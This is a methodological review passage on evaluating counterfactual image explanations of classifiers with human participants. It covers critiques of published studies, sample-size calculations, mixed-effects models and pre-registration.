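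In the human evaluation, 31 people looked at street scenes that the classifier had labelled "stop", meaning that the car should not drive on. Each scene came with a numbered sequence of edits. Participants marked the edit at which the label should change to "move", or answered that it should not change. They also judged whether the image had severe visual errors.

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier changed its label | Edits until people would have changed it | Images without severe errors |
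|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.71% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.66% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.01% |

DenseNet, EfficientNet and Swin are ordinary image classifiers. The two Claude models take text as well as images, and the researchers gave them written instructions for labelling the scenes. In one example, the first edit removed the car blocking the road, and people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the scene as one where the driver could move. DenseNet's label changed only after six edits, which also removed the pavement on the left and a building on the right.

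Spanos and colleagues take the gap as a sign that ordinary classifiers do not use the same concepts as people to classify the scenes. But the sequence of edits stopped when the classifier changed its label, so participants could mark an earlier step than the classifier's but not a later one. A classifier that switched to "move" after a trivial edit would have produced a short sequence and a small gap, unless people chose the option that the label should not change, and Spanos and colleagues do not explain how they counted those answers.

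The Claude models also had an advantage. They were instructed to decide "based on its surroundings" whether the car had to stop, which is close to the rule people use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped plan the edits, including where to place new objects and, in one version of the method, which edit to make next.

Errors in the images accumulate with each edit, which further complicates the comparison. If a classifier changes its label only after six edits, the cause may be the errors instead of the missing building. The paper is also inconsistent about how common the errors are. Its text describes 59.7% of DenseNet's images as visually incorrect, but its table and appendix give 59.7% as the share that is correct.

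This evaluation shows why people might wrongly predict what a classifier will do. Someone who assumed that DenseNet judged the scene as they did would have expected the label to change three edits before it did. A forward prediction task like the one in *OCTET*, which also used driving scenes, could test whether seeing the edits would correct that assumption. This evaluation did not ask participants to predict a classifier's output, and it did not measure preference or satisfaction.

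### Asking people to draw the counterfactual

Delaney and colleagues had people make the counterfactuals themselves with a pen and an eraser, whereas an algorithm produced them in all of these studies. They trained a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.93% accuracy, then picked 50 of the 107 test digits it had misclassified. In individual sessions, 42 computer science students saw each of these digits with its wrong and correct labels and had to edit the image so that the program would label it correctly. If the program had labeled a 5 as a 3, for example, they had to edit the image "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". Half of the students received only this instruction, and the other half were also told to make the smallest possible changes.

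A pilot study with five students used 30 drawings from QuickDraw, the sketching game that Cai and colleagues had studied. A second network, trained to recognise bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas, had mislabelled all 30.

The researchers compared the students' edits with those of four algorithms. One of them, Min-Edit, is the method that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It looks for the image I′ that makes

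(b(I′) − p)² + λ‖I − I′‖₁

as small as possible, where I is the original, b(I′) is the probability that the classifier gives the new class, and p is the probability the researchers want it to reach. The second term adds up the changes to all the pixels, and λ sets how heavily they count. CEM-PN and VLK add penalties for images that look unlike the training data, and VLK also pulls the image towards typical members of the new class. Revise searches among the images that a generative model can produce.

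On the digits, people changed far more of the picture than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did (p < 0.001 for each). Only Revise made changes of a similar size. Students who had to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than the three algorithms. They also tended to add strokes instead of erasing them. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew in the rotor blades, while the algorithms made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels.

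The network was also more confident in the people's versions. Delaney and colleagues ran it many times with random parts switched off and averaged its confidence, which was 0.94 for the people's digits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms'. On the drawings, the figures were 0.71 and between 0.16 and 0.34. The people's versions were also the most similar to typical members of the correct class, judged by how the network processes them. Their advantage was less clear on other measures. When the digits were used to train a simple classifier, the people's versions scored 50.05 and VLK's 49.25. Revise did best on a measure of how closely an image fits in with its neighbours in the data.

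These comparisons used the average of all the students' versions of each picture. That average can't be further from the original than the individual drawings are on average, so the students' actual edits were, on average, at least as large as the paper reports. But averaging also smooths out individual quirks, so it probably made the students' versions look more typical than most of them were, while the algorithms' images weren't averaged.

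The task may also have encouraged large edits. The published procedure mentions no feedback on whether the program would now read the digit correctly, so a sensible student would change more than seemed necessary. The network had also misread every picture, and the students knew the right answer. Repairing a badly written 5 is a different task from imagining how a clear 5 could turn into a 3. The paper concludes that people prefer counterfactuals close to typical members of the other class, but the study measured what people produce when they try to correct a program, and nobody chose between two explanations.

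### Should counterfactual images change as little as possible?

By the standard definition, a counterfactual image is as close as possible to the original, and many methods measure that distance in pixels. Delaney and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt pixel distance as a measure. A rotor blade takes up many pixels, but a person sees it as one missing part. Delaney and colleagues argue that people do make minimal changes, but count them in meaningful features. Spanos and colleagues' method similarly counts objects and compares their meanings.

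The results are only a weak reason to aim for typical examples, because a small change shows roughly where the classifier's answer switches. If a lung needs to become only slightly clearer for the label to change to "normal", the viewer learns something about the threshold that a textbook healthy lung would not show. A larger change also introduces more differences, so the viewer can't tell which of them were needed to change the label.

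Ilanchezian and colleagues had to balance removing signs of disease from retinal photographs against leaving the rest of the image unchanged. With a strong penalty for moving away from the original, 27% of the diseased photographs kept their label when the method tried to make them healthy, and traces of damage sometimes remained. With a weaker penalty, 6% kept their label. An even weaker penalty removed the damage completely in most cases but also redrew the blood vessels, which could mislead someone into thinking the classifier relied on their shape. The researchers chose an intermediate setting by looking at the images.

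An experiment by Kuhl and colleagues (2022) suggests that the counterfactuals people find plausible may not be the ones that help them. Participants learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. Delaney and colleagues report that these participants showed no sign of being able to tell the two kinds apart. The task was abstract and did not use photographs, but unlike the drawing studies it measured learning.

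Typical examples still make sense for teaching people to recognise birds or butterflies, because a learner needs to know what a Viceroy usually looks like. Mac Aodha and colleagues' algorithm deliberately favoured such examples. People checking a classifier instead need to know the smallest visible change that alters its answer.

### Trust without prediction

How much people trust a system can also be a poor measure of how well they understand it. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which a simulated app advised people with diabetes on insulin. Neither counterfactual nor example-based explanations improved participants' predictions compared with no explanation, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

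The X-ray study found no clear difference in trust ratings between the counterfactual group and the group with LIME heatmaps, although the two groups' predictions differed widely. With about 39 people per group, the study could have missed a small or medium difference in trust, but it would almost certainly have found one as large as the difference in prediction. Trust ratings alone would have given a hospital no clear reason to choose one type of explanation over the other.

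## Designing a study that could show an effect

Most counterfactual methods are not tested on users at all, even with a satisfaction rating. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers on methods for all kinds of data and found that 36 (31%) included some kind of user study. Of the 100 that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people, and only seven compared it with another method on users. Delaney and colleagues use the review's 7% figure as the share of methods tested on users, but it refers to those seven papers. The 21% in the review's abstract appears to be the same 25 papers divided by 117.

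Newer counts cover explanation methods in general. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, cite an estimate that about 20% of evaluations involve people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The 0.7% figure is probably much too low, because Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but their published search terms do not cover "user study", the phrase Sixt and colleagues use in their abstract.

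For counterfactual methods, the 2021 count still seems to be the best available. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) relies on it, and so do Röber, Goedhart and colleagues in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), although they misread the 7% as the share of method papers with any user evaluation. Keane and colleagues also criticised the tests, many of which had few participants, unsuitable statistics or irreproducible designs. A team can avoid most of these faults through decisions it makes before recruiting anyone.

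### A claim that can turn out false

Suppose a team has built a new generator of counterfactual images and wants to test it on a classifier that tells auklets from cormorants. Like the classifier that Ana and Ben studied, this one relies partly on whether the background is water or cliff.

A testable claim specifies the participants, the task and the comparison. "Our images help people understand the classifier" is too vague, because a good result on any kind of task would seem to confirm it. A better claim would be that adults with no training in birds or machine learning predict the classifier's labels for new photographs more accurately after studying 16 photographs with generated counterfactuals than similar adults do after studying real photographs. A positive result would not show that the images help ornithologists or work for other classifiers.

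The task should be one that people cannot do well without knowing something about the classifier. The team could use 24 new photographs, shown without explanations, which removes the label leakage that was possible in the X-ray study. It could choose them so that the classifier labels half of them "auklet" and is wrong about half of the photographs given each label. Then, as in the X-ray study, people cannot score above 50% by using expert knowledge of the subject or by always giving the same answer. This selection makes the classifier seem less accurate than it is, so the team should not use the same photographs to measure trust.

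A pilot can show whether the task leaves room for improvement. Sixt and colleagues ran their first study to check this. If the bird team's pilot participants score 90% without explanations, the main study can't show much of a benefit, however good the images are.

### Equal information for every group

The claim compares counterfactual images with real photographs, so the study needs a group for each. It also needs a third group that sees only the 16 practice photographs and their labels, in case the real photographs make participants perform worse. A fourth group with saliency maps would be useful only if the team wanted to make a claim about saliency maps, and it would need as many people as each of the others.

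The two main groups should differ only in the kind of picture they see. For each practice photograph, one group gets a generated counterfactual and the other gets a real photograph with the opposite label, matched as closely as possible for pose. Both see the classifier's label and confidence for every picture, and all three groups have the same total study time.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), tested whether people learn more when they control how a program generates counterfactuals. They show how hard it is to equalise information across conditions. Earlier studies had often compared an interactive display with a fixed one that contained less information, so any benefit could have come from the extra information.

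The study's 64 participants, all students in technical subjects, spent 30 minutes in a laboratory studying a classifier. It used no images. Each case was a row of numbers labelled A to F, and participants had to work out which of the features A to E influenced the outcome, F. Everyone could choose among the same ten cases and request new sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. The program's settings controlled which features the counterfactuals tended to change. One group had fixed settings, the second had settings that the program varied at random, and the third adjusted the settings with sliders.

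On questions about the classifier, the three groups averaged 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 points out of 10, with no significant difference. But with about 21 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference between two groups (d of about 0.9), and the high scores left little room for improvement. People with sliders reported more frustration than either other group and felt they understood the classifier less well than people with fixed settings did.

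The groups also had equal access to information but did not see equal amounts of it. People with sliders selected cases and requested counterfactuals 124 times on average, compared with 63 times for people with fixed settings. The bird team could avoid this difference by fixing the pictures and the time, but an equal number of pictures does not guarantee equal information. The Two4Two groups, for example, saw the same number of images but different numbers of animals. That kind of difference is part of what the study tests, so the team should describe it instead of trying to remove it.

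### Choosing the photographs

The team should draw the photographs at random from a collection that it did not use to develop the generator. If the team picks them by hand, it will tend to pick ones the generator works well on.

Some counterfactual images will fail to change the classifier's label. The team can leave them out, as Mertes and colleagues did with the shoes, but then its result applies only to photographs for which the method works, and people who use the method in practice will also see its failures. The study is more informative if the team keeps these images, shows the label the classifier gives each one, and reports the failure rate. A team that wants to know whether successful counterfactuals can help at all has a good reason to leave the failures out, as long as it limits its claim to successful counterfactuals.

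One set of 16 practice photographs is not enough, as the confusing lesson on Chinese characters showed. Zemni and colleagues used five sets in their driving study, but ten or more would be better. Adding sets requires more images but not more participants.

### Training, checks and exclusions

Participants need to understand what they are looking at before the team can test what they learn from it. Sixt and colleagues' videos, written summaries and comprehension tests are a good example to follow. For the bird images, the training should explain that a feature can influence the classifier without deciding every case, since many participants in the Two4Two study assumed otherwise. All groups should get this training, or the study would partly measure its effect.

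The team should test people's general knowledge of birds and classifiers before randomly assigning them to groups, so that excluding those who fail can't make the groups differ. If people fail a later test about their own explanation, the failure may reflect how confusing the explanation is, and excluding them could make the groups differ. The main analysis should therefore include people who struggle with the counterfactual images. A second analysis without them can show how much that decision affects the results.

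Different rules produce very different exclusion rates. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of conversational help for people reading AI explanations, excluded only people who failed two attention checks, which removed 4 of 320. Kölmel and colleagues excluded anyone who got a single comprehension question wrong, which removed six people. Sixt and colleagues read the written answers and removed 48 of 240 people. An automatic rule, such as a minimum time spent on the answers, misses more poor answers than a careful reader does, but researchers can't apply it more strictly to one group than to another.

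### How many people

The sample size depends on the smallest effect the team wants to detect. Researchers often assume a conventional medium effect. That assumption led to 53 people per condition in *Explanation Navigator* and at least 106 per group in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a study of explanations for algorithmic decisions. The Two4Two study, the best available comparison of counterfactual images with real ones, suggests a much smaller effect on overall scores.

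Sixt and colleagues reported that effect as r = 0.091. For two groups of equal size, the conversion to d is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.18.

The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 470.

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level, in standard errors, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to exceed it 80% of the time. With groups of 62 and 71 people, the numbers Sixt and colleagues analysed, a study would detect a true effect of 0.18 less than one time in five. Only an observed d of about 0.34 or more would be significant, so any significant result in the expected direction would exaggerate the effect by a factor of nearly two or more.

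This calculation is approximate because its formulas assume scores that follow a bell curve, whereas a Two4Two score can take only six values, from none to five correct, and many people scored near the top. The rank-based test that Sixt and colleagues used needs about 5% more people if the scores do follow a bell curve. A one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage of counterfactuals, would reduce the required 470 people per group to about 370. Correcting for two comparisons would instead raise the 470 to about 570.

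The greatest uncertainty is in the size of the effect. With 133 people, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.53. If the true d is 0.53, fewer than 60 people per group would be enough to detect the effect. At the lower end of the interval, real images are better than counterfactuals, so no sample size would show a benefit of counterfactuals.

Sixt and colleagues estimated that repeating their study with one explanation and the baseline would cost about £1,400. If this covers their original 80 people per group, it comes to £8.75 per person. They excluded 27 of the 160 people in these two groups. At that exclusion rate, a team would need to recruit about 1,130 people to have 940 left, which would cost roughly £9,900.

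| Effect to detect (d) | People analysed per group | Cost without exclusions | Cost with Two4Two's exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | £1,100 | £1,350 |
| 0.3 | 175 | £3,100 | £3,700 |
| 0.18 | 470 | £8,200 | £9,900 |

These costs assume that spending rises in proportion to the number of people. They leave out pilot studies and the work of reading five written answers from each of more than a thousand people. Pilot studies can be expensive. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 in total, including pilots and software, and estimated that repeating both of their studies would cost half as much.

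An effect of 0.18 would probably not be worth £9,900 to someone choosing between the two explanations. The 3.7-point difference on Two4Two is just under one more correct answer for every five people, and an organisation would have to use an invertible network to gain it. Even a small benefit might be worthwhile if the method could be applied to an existing classifier at almost no cost.

A study of the colour question alone could be much smaller. If the counterfactual group's true advantage on that question were the 23 points observed, replicating it would require only about 57 people per group. Sixt and colleagues did not pre-register that comparison, so the true difference is probably smaller. A cautious team would plan for half the observed advantage, which needs about 265 people per group. That is still far fewer than 470, and the result would be more useful to someone looking for biases.

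A longer test also increases power. Five yes-or-no questions measure a person's knowledge very roughly. If half of the variance in those scores is noise, using ten questions of the same kind would reduce the required sample by about a quarter.

### Many answers from the same people and photographs

If 60 people each answer 24 questions, the team has 1,440 answers, but these are not 1,440 independent pieces of evidence. A person who has worked out that the background matters will get most of the difficult photographs right, and someone who hasn't will get most of them wrong. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the answers of one person are. With m answers per person, the number of independent answers is roughly the total divided by

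1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Even when ρ is only 0.1, this divisor is 3.3, so the 1,440 answers carry about as much information as 440 independent ones. Treating all 1,440 as independent makes the p-value too small, which is probably why Goyal and colleagues' results look stronger when recalculated that way than in their own analysis.

Answers about the same photograph are also correlated, because some photographs, such as one of an auklet half hidden by a rock, are difficult for everyone. If all groups see the same photographs, this difficulty affects them equally, but the explanations may still help more with some photographs than others.

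A *mixed-effects model* estimates these sources of variation together with the effect of the explanation. For the comparison between counterfactual images and real photographs, let p be the probability that person i correctly predicts the classifier's label for photograph j. The model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁gᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼgᵢ.

The left-hand side turns a probability into a number that can take any value. On the right, β₀ is the starting level and gᵢ is 1 for people who saw counterfactual images and 0 for people who saw real photographs. The study is meant to estimate β₁, the average advantage of the counterfactual images. The term uᵢ allows some people to be better at the task than others, vⱼ allows some photographs to be easier, and wⱼ allows the counterfactual images to help more with some photographs than with others. The model treats the people and photographs as samples from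 larger populations, so the uncertainty in the estimate of β₁ reflects how much the result might change with new people and new photographs.

Recruiting more people does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of photographs. Suppose counterfactual images improve accuracy by 10 points on average, but the benefit varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 24 photographs, the standard error from this source alone is 20/√24, or about 4 points. The team can halve this error by showing each person 24 photographs drawn at random from a pool of 96.

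Röber and colleagues used a model of this kind in a study of house price predictions, because each of their 236 participants gave dozens of answers. They included a term for each person but none for each house, so their results account for differences between people but give less reason to expect the same effect with other houses.

The statistical model for the bird study needs another term for the set of practice photographs, because the set influences all of a person's answers. Similarly, if everyone studies a single classifier, no statistical model can show how the counterfactual images would work with another one. Training several classifiers with different biases and dividing participants among them would help, and might not require more people.

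The formula that gave 470 people assumed one score per person, so the team can't use it directly for this model. The team can instead simulate the study by generating data with an assumed benefit and assumed differences among people and among photographs, then running the planned analysis. It repeats this a thousand times, and the share of simulated studies with a significant result is the estimated power.

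### Fixing the analysis in advance

By this point the team has made enough decisions to write a pre-registration. Sixt and colleagues used a public form with eight questions, including whether they had already collected data, how they would measure the outcome, whom they would exclude and how many people they would recruit. They planned to exclude people who took more than 77 minutes, answered the questions about the features in under 30 seconds, or used a device smaller than a tablet. They expected that the scores would not follow a bell curve and named the statistical test they would use in that case, along with another in case the scores did.

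Their form also left too much room for judgment about whom to exclude. They did not plan to exclude anyone who passed the automatic checks, unless the written answers revealed a serious misunderstanding. They later excluded 48 people, all under this exception. The bird team could use examples to define a serious misunderstanding, or commit to reporting the main result both with and without the people it excludes.

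The plan should name one main outcome and one main comparison. Röber and colleagues' results show why. Their participants estimated house prices with help from an AI. Some saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative value for each feature, and others saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range. People with intervals made significantly smaller errors than people without explanations, while people with ordinary counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079). According to the abstract, intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. But the estimated benefits were close, at about 0.16 for intervals and 0.12 for ordinary counterfactuals on the same scale, and the direct comparison found no significant difference between the types of explanation. If the bird team claims that counterfactual images are better than real photographs, it has to compare the two directly.

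The team should also decide in advance what would count as a negative result. Suppose it considers a benefit of less than five percentage points too small to matter. If the whole confidence interval lies below five, it can conclude that the images do not help enough. If the interval runs from −4 to 12, the result is inconclusive. Both results could have p-values above 0.05, so the p-value alone would not distinguish them.

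### Researchers who test their own method

Most of the image studies tested a method the researchers had invented. Researchers know their own method better than its competitors and want it to succeed, which can influence many reasonable decisions without any dishonesty. Akula and colleagues cleaned up their own explanations by hand, and Olson and colleagues used a stronger setting to make the faulty agent's images easier to read.

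Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the wider literature. Some teams compared their explanations with an obviously worse alternative, such as one containing grammatical errors, or asked people whether they found the method explainable. Thirteen of the 128 papers with human studies did not report how many people took part. Many did not disclose participants' backgrounds or relationship to the researchers, so readers can't tell whether the participants were colleagues with a reason to respond favorably.

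Pre-registration prevents only some of this, because a team can pre-register a weak comparison. The bird team could invite the developers of a competing method to choose its settings and approve how participants see it. Someone who doesn't know which method is new could select the photographs and analyse the data with the groups labelled only A and B.

Independent replication is a stronger safeguard, but it depends on the original team sharing its materials. Sixt and colleagues shared theirs, so another group can repeat the study, paying only for participants. The original team designed the sorted grid and proposed it as a benchmark, so it had an interest in the result. A replication by developers of counterfactual generators would be a useful check because they would have the opposite incentive.

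### Crowd workers, students and experts

Crowd workers and students are easier to recruit than the people who would use explanations at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts. Researchers also often don't report what participants know. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, of which 34 reported participants' knowledge of AI and 57 their knowledge of the subject.

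Laypeople are a sensible choice for studies with invented animals, and testing them can show whether people can read an explanation at all. But it can't show whether a radiologist would recognise an X-ray classifier's reliance on a hospital's tag as a fault, for the same reason that Ben could not judge the seabird classifier.

Experts who take part in the study might predict the classifier's labels by making their own diagnosis, which could hide what they learn about the classifier. It is therefore even more important to include many of the classifier's errors in the test. The team should also measure expertise with a short test, because people can misjudge their own knowledge. Knowledge of X-rays is separate from knowledge of neural networks, so the team needs to say which kind of expert it recruited.

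The main difficulty is sample size. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), studies in that field had 34.5 participants on average. Two groups of 17 can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1 or larger. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants, and the researchers acknowledged this as a limitation in only six of them.

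A within-subjects design makes better use of scarce experts. Each radiologist could study one classifier with counterfactual images and another with real images, with the order and pairing randomized. If participants' two scores correlate at 0.5, about 34 people are enough to detect a medium effect, compared with 128 with two separate groups. This works only if the two classifiers have different faults, because otherwise a radiologist who discovers the hospital tag in the first will look for it in the second. Even then, finding any fault makes people more suspicious, so only the first round shows how well an unsuspecting expert does.
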